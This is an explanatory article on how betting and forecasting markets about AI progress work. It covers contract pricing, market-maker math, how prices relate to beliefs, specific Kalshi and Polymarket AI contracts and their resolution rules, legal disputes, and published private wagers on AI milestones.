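# Betting and forecasting markets on AI progress: how they work and what they do to beliefs, incentives and welfare

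## What is a bet on AI progress, and what does its price mean?

A bet on AI progress is an agreement that moves money from one person to another depending on what AI can do, or what happens to the companies that build it, by a stated date. Two researchers might bet privately on whether a machine will prove a particular theorem before 2030, or strangers on an exchange might trade contracts on which company will have the top-rated chatbot at the end of the month. An investor who buys shares in a chip maker also takes a position on AI, but a less direct one, because the share price depends on many other things. Traded contracts have a public price, which journalists and researchers often treat as the probability of the event. How reliable that interpretation is depends on who trades, how much money each of them has, and why they trade.

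### The contract and its two sides

The basic instrument on an exchange is the event contract, which pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A resolution rule sets out which source, date and criterion decide whether it pays. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* describes how the US exchange matches a buyer of Yes with a buyer of No, who together pay $1. If the Yes buyer pays 72 cents, the No buyer pays 28. Once the outcome is known, the exchange applies the resolution rule and one of the two receives the whole dollar. Either buyer can sell earlier at the market price, so someone who bought Yes can profit from a change of opinion even if the event never happens.

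A contract has two prices. The bid is the most anyone currently offers to pay, and the ask is the least anyone will accept. In the example in Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, buyers offer 71 cents each for 75,000 Yes contracts, and sellers offer 5,010 at 74 cents. The same offers, expressed as prices for No contracts, give a bid of 26 cents and an ask of 29. An implied probability is the price read as a percentage. People who quote one usually use the midpoint between the bid and the ask, as the magazine Asterisk (2026) notes, which here gives 72.5%.

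The quantities on offer matter as much as the prices. About $3,700 buys every Yes contract on offer at 74 cents, and the next buyer has to pay more. A sceptic who wanted to push the bid below 71 cents would have to buy 75,000 No contracts at 29 cents, for $21,750. Liquidity is a market's capacity to absorb trades without much change in price, and in Kalshi's example there is far more of it for buyers of No than for buyers of Yes.

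### Real money, play money, scores and private wagers

Kalshi and its rival Polymarket are real-money exchanges that together handle billions of dollars of trades a month. Most of this trading has nothing to do with AI. Sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, according to Asterisk. Manifold works in much the same way but uses play money, and it lets users write their own questions, which neither real-money exchange allows.

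Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading contracts. The site combines the entries into a group forecast and scores the users once the outcome is known. Some of its tournaments pay prizes. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, an essay in the newsletter Empiricrafting, called the financial incentives on Metaculus small. A Metaculus employee replied in the comments that the site's tournament on labour automation had a $35,000 prize pool, $30,000 of it for accuracy. Forecasters can win part of that money but don't stake any of their own.

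In a private wager, two people agree on the terms themselves and rely on each other to pay. Their stakes still give some information about their beliefs. If one person stakes $300 against the other's $100, the first breaks even with a 75% chance of winning, so presumably the first thinks their chance is higher than that and the second thinks it is lower. But there is no market price that other people can trade at or move.

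### Two ways to run an exchange

Kalshi's market is an order book, a list of people's offers that the exchange matches against each other. Kalshi's *Order types* distinguishes a quick order, which executes immediately at the best available prices, from a limit order, for which the trader names a price and may have to wait for someone to accept it. On an obscure question, a limit order may never be accepted. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) points out that posting one there is a poor idea anyway, because it reveals what the trader thinks with little chance of any benefit. A market with few traders therefore attracts few others.

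The alternative is an automated market maker, a sponsor-funded program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. The best-known design, by the economist Robin Hanson, builds on scoring rules, which pay a single forecaster so that they expect to earn the most by reporting their true beliefs. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gave probability r to the outcome that then occurs receives a fixed amount plus b × ln(r), where b sets the size of the stakes. In Hanson's design, described in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), anyone can replace the current forecast with a new one if they agree to make the payment due to the previous forecaster in return for the payment due on their own. The intermediate payments cancel, so the sponsor's net payment depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many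 people traded in between.

Traders need not know any of this, since they simply buy contracts. In the version that Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, set out, the program tracks the number of contracts in circulation for each of n possible outcomes, q₁ to qₙ, and computes a cost function:

C(q) = b × ln( e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b) )

A trade costs C after the trade minus C before it. The price per share for a very small purchase of outcome i is e^(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum inside the logarithm, so the prices of all the outcomes always add up to $1.

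On a Yes/No question with b = $100 and no contracts yet sold, Yes and No each start at 50 cents. A risk-neutral trader who believes the probability of Yes is 70% does best by buying Yes until its price reaches 70 cents, which takes 84.7 contracts and costs $51.08. The trader gains $33.65 if the event happens and loses the $51.08 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of $8.23 at the trader's own 70% estimate. With b = $1,000, the cost, gain and expected profit would all be ten times as large, and spending $51.08 would barely move the price.

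The sponsor's loss is capped. If all n outcomes start at the same price, the cap is b × ln(n), which is $69.31 in this example and $230.26 for a question with ten outcomes. *LOPMM* (2026) gives the result for any opening price: the sponsor loses b times the logarithm of the ratio of the winning outcome's final price to its opening price. A sponsor who opens at 5 cents therefore risks losing about $300 if the event happens after traders have become sure of it. Hanson shows that sponsors minimise their expected loss by opening at the probability they believe. For a sponsor who believes the probability is 5%, that expected loss is at most $20, against $69 for opening at 50 cents. More liquidity costs the sponsor more, and better design can only partly avoid this. Chen and Pennock prove that, for a given maximum loss, no market maker of the kind they study can offer more liquidity than another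 at every price level.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) says that market scoring rules power Polymarket and Kalshi. Kalshi's own help pages, however, describe an order book, so its prices may not be set by a sponsor's program.

### When a price is a probability

Kalshi's *How are prices determined* promises contract prices that "accurately reflect the consensus opinion of the market participants". There is a set of assumptions under which something close to this is true. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, suppose that every trader maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. Such a person counts each doubling of wealth as an equal gain, and so never stakes everything on an uncertain event. Facing a price m, a trader with wealth w and belief p then buys

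w × (p − m) / (m × (1 − m))

contracts, where a negative number means buying No. The market clears when purchases of Yes and No balance, and that happens exactly when m equals the average belief, with each trader's belief weighted by their wealth.

Suppose one trader has $300 and believes the event is 80% likely, and another has $100 and believes it is 40% likely. The average of their beliefs, weighted by money, is (300 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) / 400, or 70%. At a price of 70 cents, the first trader wants 300 × 0.1 / 0.21, or about 143, Yes contracts, and the second wants about 143 No contracts, so they trade. The simple average of their beliefs is 60%. The price differs from a consensus in the ordinary sense because it gives more weight to the trader with more money.

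Settlement then changes the weights. If the event happens, the first trader ends with about $343 and the second with $57; if it does not, both have $200. If they again held beliefs of 80% and 40% about a later contract, it would trade at about 74 cents if the first event had happened and 60 cents if it had not. Wolfers and Zitzewitz see a possible advantage in this, because good forecasters grow richer and their views then get more weight.

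The result depends heavily on how traders treat risk. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) assumes that traders care only about expected winnings and have limited budgets, so each one stakes their whole budget on the side they think is underpriced. With the same two traders, the price would then be 75 cents, because $300 buys 400 Yes contracts at 75 cents and $100 buys 400 No contracts at 25 cents. It would still be 75 cents if the optimist thought Yes was 99% likely, because only the side each trader picks and the size of their budget affect the price.

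If there are many traders and their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs, the price settles where it equals the share of traders whose beliefs are above it. From a price of 70 cents, an observer can therefore infer only that 70% of traders think the event is more than 70% likely. The traders' average belief could be anywhere from 49% to 91%. It is 49% (0.7 × 0.7) if those 70% have beliefs barely above the price and everyone else thinks the event is impossible, and 91% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7) if those 70% are certain and everyone else's beliefs are just below the price. For a price m, the range runs from m² to 2m − m², so it is widest at 50 cents (25% to 75%) and narrows as the price approaches 0 or $1.

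These are worst cases, and Manski advises caution in applying them to real markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that his assumptions consistently produce the largest gaps between price and average belief. When they spread beliefs evenly over a ten-point range and try several ordinary degrees of risk aversion, the price is usually within about a percentage point of the average belief. They also examine a contract on George W. Bush's re-election, which was priced at 55 cents on the eve of the 2004 vote, when 62% of people polled thought he was the likelier winner. Every combination of preferences and beliefs that they fit to those two facts gives an average belief close to 55%.

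But their defence weakens as opinions spread out, and they allow that it may fail when beliefs split into two camps. Beliefs about AI could easily split this way. Empiricrafting describes forecasters who expect AI to surpass most human workers soon, and economists who expect slow adoption with many bottlenecks. A price of 50 cents on a question that divides those groups could mean that everybody is unsure, or that half the money comes from traders who are nearly certain of Yes and half from traders who are nearly certain of No.

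Marginal Revolution's blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper a red herring, arguing that nobody had claimed the price was the average belief. Advocates of these markets claim that the price predicts the event well. This is a fair distinction, although Kalshi now more or less says on its help page that the price is the average belief. A price can forecast an event well without matching the average belief, so evidence on one question does not settle the other.

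### Why anybody takes the other side

People trade event contracts either to profit from a price they think is wrong (speculating) or to reduce a risk they already carry (hedging). Suppose a translator with $300 will lose $100 of income if a certain AI product appears this year, and thinks this is 60% likely. At 60 cents, a Yes contract offers no expected profit. But if the translator spends $60 on 100 of them, they end the year with $240 whether or not the product appears. Someone who dislikes risk would therefore pay 60 cents, or even a little more. Enough buyers like that would raise the price above the probability that anyone assigns to the event. Hanson (2003) observes in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that most financial markets begin as places to hedge and attract speculators later. For AI's effects on jobs, Empiricrafting finds that firms have not yet created enough demand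 for hedging, so trading depends on speculators.

Speculation between rational traders is hard to explain because, before fees, whatever one wins the other loses, so each should wonder what the other knows. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot end with different ones if their conclusions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, drew the consequence for markets, known as the no-trade theorem. If rational traders, none of whom enjoys risk for its own sake, have already made every exchange that suits them all and agree on how to interpret evidence, new private information gives them no reason to trade again.

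In their example, two people consider an even bet of $1 on an event, and the world is in one of five states. The first can tell only whether the state is 1 or 2, 3 or 4, or 5. The second can tell only whether it is 1, 2 or 3, or 4 or 5. The state is in fact 3. Knowing it is 3 or 4, the first puts the chance of the event at two in three. Knowing it is 2 or 3, the second puts it at one in three. If each considers only their own evidence, both accept, the first betting on the event and the second against it. But in state 1 the second would know the state exactly, see that the event is likely, and refuse. So if the first sees "1 or 2" and the second still accepts, the state must be 2, where the event is unlikely, and the first should refuse too. By the same reasoning, starting from state 5, the second should refuse on seeing "4 or 5". Both therefore accept only in state 3, where they now know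 the chance is exactly even, and even the slightest dislike of risk would make them refuse there too.

People manage only part of this reasoning. Experiments mostly find that they get through about two steps of thinking about what others know, and Galanis found a similar limit in language models that traded in groups of three. Each model held some private clues, which together gave the answer. The median market price of the correct outcome came close to $1 in the easier set-ups, but in the hardest it was 50 cents, no better than chance. Stronger models tested in April 2026 did not combine the clues any more often in that set-up. Some people also bet just for the excitement, a motive that Wolfers and Zitzewitz consider plausible where stakes are low. Finally, if a sponsor subsidises the market maker and expects to lose money, traders as a group can expect to gain it, so the theorem does not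 apply to such a market, according to Chen and Pennock.

The remaining explanation is belief disagreement, which means that people assign different probabilities to the same event even when they know each other's views. The no-trade theorem allows trade based on disagreement in two cases. Traders may start with different probabilities, in which case they will bet when the market opens, but later private information gives them no further reason to trade. They may also disagree about what evidence means, in which case Milgrom and Stokey show that even a public announcement can set off new trades. For example, when a new benchmark score is published, one trader may see it as a step towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, a label for AI that matches people across most tasks), while another sees it as a sign that the test has become too easy. Each may then expect to profit by betting against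 the other, even though neither has private information.

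## Which AI outcomes can be traded, and how are the contracts written?

Two traders who disagree about what a benchmark score means can bet against each other only if their contract settles on something neither has to interpret. Kalshi and Polymarket therefore write most of their AI contracts on facts that someone else publishes, such as a leaderboard ranking, a company's announcement or a stock-market value. Much of what people argue about in AI can't be settled this way, and the exchanges list few contracts on it.

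### What the exchanges list

One of the most heavily traded questions is which company's model will rank first on Arena at the end of the month. Arena is a website where users see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. A statistical method similar to chess's Elo ratings turns the votes into a score for each model, as Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) explains. A model that leads another by d points has a probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of winning a vote against it. On 24 November 2026 the top two models, both Google's, scored 1,539 and 1,528, which gives the first a 51.6% chance of winning a vote against the second.

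Polymarket opens a new market on this question every month. Trading came to $36.3 million for December 2025 but only $4.2 million for October 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). The site advertises sign-up offers for the exchanges but takes these figures from the exchanges' own data feeds. Over the twelve months to October, Polymarket's total was about $187 million. Kalshi's monthly question, which asks for a particular model instead of a company, drew about $11 million. (The two exchanges count volume differently, so the comparison is rough.)

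Kalshi also runs year-end markets. One is on which company will have the best AI overall, and it settles on Arena. Another, described in 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), is on who will lead the coding section of LiveBench, a set of tests whose questions are regularly rewritten so that models can't memorise the answers. Longterm Wiki recorded Anthropic's price in the coding market as 44 cents in February, and it rose to nearly 60 cents by late August. The same wiki page mentions a Kalshi contract on whether a model would score 1,550 or more by July. If that means an Arena score, as the size of the number suggests, the leading text model was still short of it in late November.

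People also bet on when a model will come out. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. In mid-2026, a Kalshi contract on Google releasing Gemini 3.5 Pro before 1 August cost 50 cents for Yes and 56 cents for No, according to SailGP's marketing guide *Best AI Prediction Market Sites of 2026* (2026).

In late October, Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing set off another round of trading. Polymarket opened more than a dozen markets on it, and the one on timing had drawn $6 million by 28 October, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026). Kalshi's traders could bet on which bank would lead the offering. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* has a separate contract for each range of valuations. Polymarket also has a contract on whether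 the "AI bubble" will burst, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reports its price.

Kalshi and Polymarket both have contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reproduces Kalshi's rule, and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces Polymarket's.

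| Question | Exchange | Implied probability | Volume | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with the top Arena text model, end of November | Polymarket | Google 97.25%, Anthropic 1.45% | $1.95 million, including Kalshi's version | 24 November | DeFi Rate |
| Best AI, end of 2026 | Kalshi | Claude (Anthropic) 66.2%, ChatGPT 14.5%, Grok 9.4% | $8.72 million | 14 August | Lance! |
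| Anthropic's valuation at listing | Polymarket | $1.5–1.75 trillion 65.5%, $1.75–2 trillion 18% | $319,365 | 4 November | Polymarket |
| AI bubble bursts by end of year | Polymarket | 6% | not given | 10 October | 24/7 Wall St. |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | 12% | $78,000 | 3 June | ClearMarket |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi | before 2027 15%, before 2028 26%, before 2030 44% | not given | April | Solflare |

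The AGI prices are months old and may have changed a lot since. All the volumes are small compared with those of the big political markets. Kalshi took more than $2.5 billion in trades on the November midterm elections, according to IBTimes UK's *Prediction Markets Continue to Grow in Prominence With the US Midterms*.

Thin trading is visible in the prices. On Polymarket's valuation page, the 65.5% for the favourite bracket is the midpoint of a wide gap. Yes cost 68.3 cents to buy, while buying No at 37.3 cents was equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents. Buying one Yes contract in each of the seven brackets would have cost $1.115 and could never have returned more than $1.

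### One Kalshi contract, clause by clause

Kalshi publishes the terms of each contract in a filing to its federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Kalshi's filing *OpenAI vs. Google*, dated 1 November 2024, covers bets on the gap between the two companies' best models.

The first clause defines the "underlying", the data that settles the contract, as the overall Arena scores on a stated date. Another clause names the "source agency", the body whose published figure counts. This was LMSYS, the research group that started the leaderboard. The filing also includes a web link for convenience, but the link is not part of the binding terms. Kalshi would have to file an amendment to add another source agency.

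The contract uses the scores as of 10 a.m. Eastern time on the chosen date or, if no data are available then, on the first later date when they are. Arena's later revisions to those scores don't count.

The payout criterion determines who gets the money. Kalshi compares the highest-scoring OpenAI model with the highest-scoring Google model, and Yes pays $1 if the difference in their scores is above, below or between numbers Kalshi has chosen, called strikes. Each strike creates a separate contract and can be anywhere from 0 to 10,000 points.

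This wording is ambiguous. Suppose Google's best model leads OpenAI's by 30 points, and a trader holds Yes on "below 20". If "difference" means the size of the gap, it is 30 and the trader loses. If it means OpenAI's score minus Google's, it is −30 and the trader wins. The contract's title refers to a "difference in capability" and there are no negative strikes, both of which favour the first reading, but the payout criterion doesn't specify which one applies.

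The minimum tick, or smallest possible price change, is one cent, and prices must lie between 1 and 99 cents. So nobody can quote a probability of 0.3% or sell a nearly impossible outcome for less than a cent.

Each member may hold a position of up to $25,000 per strike. An earlier filing, Kalshi's *GPT-4.5 release date* (2024), defines such limits as a cap on the most a member can lose. On that definition, someone who buys Yes at 50 cents can hold 50,000 contracts, and can take a further $25,000 position at the next strike. By December 2024, when Kalshi filed *WH AI risk* (2024), the same $25,000 was only an "accountability level". In futures regulation, an exchange can question a trader whose position exceeds that level, or tell them to stop adding to it.

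Kalshi does not publicly explain in the filing why anyone would need this contract. It lists new versions according to "the risk management needs of Members", but its analysis of what risks the contract reduces is in a confidential appendix, along with its comments on the source agency. The contract's category doesn't explain the need either. Kalshi put the contract on the gap between two chatbots under "Political Decision", and a later contract on what the White House says about AI under "Commodity".

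### Polymarket's top-model contract

Polymarket's contracts also settle on Arena, but the details differ in ways that can change who gets paid. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* gives the terms of a December 2025 market. The winner was the company with the highest score at noon Eastern time on 31 December, with "style control" on. Arena uses this adjustment to remove the effect of an answer's length and formatting on the vote. It can change the models' ranking because some write longer and more heavily formatted answers than others.

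That market drew $2.4 million, while DeFi Rate gives $36.3 million for the main Polymarket market that month, so the two were presumably separate. Both exchanges' December 2026 markets use the leaderboard with style control off, so a trader going by last year's rule could check the wrong version and misjudge who is ahead.

In the 2025 market, ties went to the company whose name came first in the alphabet, so Anthropic would have beaten Google, and Google would have beaten xAI. According to DeFi Rate, Polymarket's rule for December 2026 instead ranks companies by Arena's rank column, then by their unrounded Arena scores. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* lists alphabetical order as the final tie-breaker for that market.

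Kalshi breaks ties by score, then by number of votes, then by which model came out first. Ties matter more on Kalshi because it uses a column called "Rank (UB)". Arena calculates this rank by counting how many models are ahead by more than the margin of error and adding one. Several models can therefore share first place, and the tie-breakers then decide the contract.

The two exchanges also check the leaderboard at different times, Kalshi at 10 a.m. and Polymarket at noon. A Polymarket contract on Google pays if any eligible Google model finishes first, while a Kalshi contract on Gemini 4 Carbon pays only if that model does. Buying Yes on Carbon at Kalshi and No on Google at Polymarket is therefore not a full hedge, because both bets lose if Google's other leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, finishes first.

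On Kalshi, all the contracts in a market can lose. In July, September and October 2026, Kalshi had not listed the winning model, so all its monthly contracts settled at No. In the LiveBench coding market, all nine contracts expire worthless if an unlisted company leads. In August, Abacus.AI held fifth place on that leaderboard with a modified version of another company's model, and Kalshi had no contract for it. A panel of eight forecasters put the chance that an unlisted company would win at 9.5%, 商傳媒 reports. The prices of the nine contracts should therefore add up to less than $1, and rescaling them to 100% would be a mistake. Polymarket's December 2025 market included a contract for "any other company" and eight blank places labelled Company A to Company H, presumably so that it could add names later.

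### Contracts that pay on an announcement

There is no leaderboard for AGI, so the exchanges rely on a statement by OpenAI. On Polymarket, Yes pays if OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)" by the end of 2026. Kalshi's rule requires OpenAI to announce "that they have attained AGI". Neither rule includes a test of what the system can do, so Yes would win if OpenAI claimed AGI for a system that most experts thought fell short, and lose if OpenAI built AGI without announcing it.

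Kalshi accepts only OpenAI as the source. Polymarket uses OpenAI first but also accepts "a consensus of credible reporting". ClearMarket, a site that grades how clear the rules are on both exchanges, gives Polymarket's rules a C, partly because they don't specify which source prevails if the two conflict.

Other announcement contracts are much more detailed. In its January 2024 filing on GPT-4.5, Kalshi specified that a beta version or a release to paying users only would count. A model called GPT-5 would not count, and its release would end trading with a payout to No. But Kalshi would also accept a model with another name if it succeeded GPT-4 "in the way that GPT-3.5 was a successor to GPT-3". When OpenAI released GPT-4o that May, traders could have argued over whether it qualified.

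Kalshi's *Altman equity* (2024) covers whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would receive a stake in the company. A Yes contract pays if Bloomberg or OpenAI reports that he has, so it settles on the report rather than directly on the fact. Options and grants that depend on performance count, but indirect stakes through venture capital funds don't.

The White House contract is the closest to the risks that worry safety researchers, but it pays out on mentions of those risks. Yes wins if any post on the White House briefing website before the chosen date includes a concern that AI could cause human extinction or permanent global catastrophe. Kalshi lists phrases that would qualify, such as "AI threat to human existence", and some that wouldn't, such as "AI could disrupt many jobs". A contract on whether an AI bill becomes law by a given date could use a similar format, with the official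 record as its source.

### Who settles a dispute

Kalshi decides disputes about its own contracts. Its filings allow it to review an outcome "at its sole discretion" before paying out, which delays payment beyond the usual deadline of one day after expiry. In the White House filing, it also reserved the right to determine the payouts itself if the source doesn't give an answer. A trader who held "below 20" in the earlier example would therefore have to convince Kalshi.

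Polymarket uses an outside system to settle contracts, the "optimistic oracle" run by the cryptocurrency project UMA. For the AGI contract, a person from an approved list proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit. The outcome stands unless somebody challenges it with a deposit of their own. If the dispute continues, people who hold UMA's token vote on the answer. The exchange therefore doesn't make the decision, but voters may own the contract they are voting on. Voters should have little to decide on most leaderboard contracts, since anyone can look up the score, but it is much harder to judge whether an executive's remark amounts to an announcement of AGI.

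### The legal position

Under US federal law, Kalshi is a designated contract market, the category that covers futures exchanges. CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) lets such an exchange list a new contract without waiting for approval if it certifies that the contract complies with the law. Kalshi sent its OpenAI–Google filing on a Friday and planned to open trading the next Monday. It gave one day's notice for the White House contract.

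The Commodity Exchange Act lets the CFTC prohibit event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Contracts on leaderboards and product launches are clearly outside that list, though a contract on an AI-assisted attack might fall within it.

Polymarket could not operate in the United States from 2022 until 2025, according to an encyclopaedia entry that accompanies Omni's *Kristersson har gått om Andersson hos Polymarket*. It now sends American customers to a separate site, polymarket.us. Its main site remains banned in several countries, including France and Italy.

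Many US states reject the federal government's view that only the CFTC may regulate these exchanges. Attorneys general of both parties, including those of New York and Utah, have sued Kalshi and Polymarket, accusing them of running illegal gambling operations, according to The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test*. The companies reply that event contracts are financial derivatives and so fall under the CFTC alone. In April 2026 the federal government sued three states that had tried to regulate the exchanges, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune.

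These cases are mostly about sports, and AI contracts are a very small part of the business. But the exchanges' defence covers event contracts in general, so if a court rejected it outright, AI contracts could become subject to state law too. *Betting on the Ballot* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites a June analysis by the Congressional Research Service of a new federal proposal on prediction markets. Kalshi certified its 2024 AI contracts under the general procedure for new products, and any change to the rules for event contracts as a class would also apply to them.

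### What nobody can easily trade

Most of the contracts with substantial trading compare one company with another. If every leading developer's models became twice as useful next year, the price of "Google has the top model" might not move at all. Kalshi's coding contract uses a test, but its payout depends on who leads, not on the score. A liquid contract on whether any model will solve a stated share of a very hard set of mathematics or research problems would give more information about progress, but none of the large AI markets above has that form. None of them depends on how many people work as translators or junior programmers, either.

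The exchanges already list many serious questions, so the shortage has another cause. Asterisk counted 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks, with $3.8 billion in total trading. Geopolitics is the largest category, and 199 of the markets follow armed conflicts and settle daily or weekly. Shipping companies and energy traders have an obvious use for prices on a war, but markets on AI's effects still lack hedgers like these.

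Metaculus covers some of the outcomes that are hard to trade, because its users can forecast without anyone taking the other side of a bet. Its long-running question on the first general AI system requires a machine to pass several tests, including assembling a model car and holding a long conversation with judges who try to expose it, so a company's announcement would not be enough. Its labour-automation tournament has questions about effects on work, for which the exchanges have no liquid contracts. But Metaculus sells no contracts, so a translator can't use it to insure against losing income.

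## How do people bet privately on AI, including on catastrophe?

Two people who disagree about something the exchanges don't list can bet with each other directly. Several pairs have published their terms, and a few of these bets have ended, one years before its deadline.

### Who decides the winner

The longest-running bet concerns the Turing test, in which judges hold text conversations with people and computers and try to tell them apart. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass by 2029. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 in stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights charity, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses.

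The Long Now Foundation holds the money through a service called Long Bets. According to Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, a fund invests the stakes, and the foundation keeps half of the growth. Every bet is at even odds, so each man must have put up $10,000. Even odds rule out many bets. If one person thinks an event is 60% likely and another is certain of it, both would bet on the event at even odds, but they could bet against each other at 4 to 1.

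*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules for a bet on whether a computer can pass the test. Each side appoints one member of a committee, and those two agree on a third. The committee picks three judges and three people whom the judges don't know. Each judge chats for two hours with each person and two hours with the computer. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. A session consists of at least three trials, but the published rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass, so the committee would have to decide.

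In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed an easier version of the Turing test. Kurzweil did not claim victory in his bet. He found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The bet was still open in September 2025, when 524 forecasters answering Metaculus' question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put his chance of winning at 85%.

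A $100 bet is too small to justify a committee to judge it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made one in June 2022 with a commenter who doubted that image models would soon handle prompts with several objects in a particular arrangement, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. They agreed on five prompts, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, at least one image was right in every detail for three of the five prompts. He claimed victory after three months, but withdrew the claim after readers disputed whether the pictures met the terms and professional raters found that they didn't. In July 2025 he announced that he had won with a newer model from OpenAI.

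*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms of a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Karnofsky, a philanthropist who works on AI risk. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, by the end of 2044, there has been a year in which Caplan finds it plausible that the world economy has changed drastically, for instance because real output has quadrupled. Caplan is the judge, so Karnofsky has to trust him to rule against himself. Karnofsky has some reason to, since Caplan has a long public record of bets and would damage it by cheating.

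### Odds and baskets of tasks

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years above 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was far too high and offered to bet up to $1,000. Their offer, in Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, lists seven events:

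- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the competition-level programming problems in a set called APPS
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run that uses more than 10³⁰ calculations or $1 billion worth of hardware
- a robot that reliably washes and stacks dishes at close to human speed
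- Tesla's self-driving software making less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They offered to bet that no more than one of these would happen by 1 January 2026, at even odds, or by 1 January 2030, at 3 to 1 in their favour. Each version had one taker. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version.

Helm-Burger breaks even on average only if there is a 75% chance that two or more of the events happen. Some readers objected that this didn't test the original claim, since someone can think there is a 30% chance of dangerous AI without being 75% sure of good benchmark scores. Barnett replied that all seven events fell far short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should expect several of them.

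The basket favoured those betting on AI progress more than it appears to. If each of the seven events had only a 25% chance of happening by 2026, independently of the others, the chance of at least two happening would be about 56%, and the sceptics would expect to lose at even odds. The true figure would differ because success on one test tends to come with success on others, but a bettor who judges the events one at a time can easily underestimate the chance that at least two will happen.

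*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms, dated 30 December 2024, of a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Six are things that ordinary adults or trained experts do, such as following the plot of a new film or writing a legal brief without invented cases. The other four are writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-quality discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Even if AI can do all of the first six, Brundage needs two of these four. If each of the ten tasks had an independent 80% chance, he would win 68% of the time.

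If Miles Brundage loses his bet with Gary Marcus on AI progress, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses, so Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance, which implies an expected loss of about $16,000 for his side. We can infer far less about Marcus's beliefs from the odds, because he should accept them if he thinks Brundage's chance is anything below 91%. Both men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from them. They have also both promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

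A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide the bet. It can count a task that no one has tried with AI, as long as AI could do it for a reasonable cost, suggested as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. That protects Brundage if nobody builds a film-watching system, but the judges would then have to decide whether AI could do something it hasn't done. Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. The main bet has more than a year to run.

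Two people betting privately usually agree on odds between those implied by their own estimates. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), describes a bet on whether the AI industry will crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt put his own chance of winning at about 25% and his opponent put it at about 4%, so any odds between 3 to 1 and 24 to 1 would have looked good to both. The outcome depends on revenue figures, including whether Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

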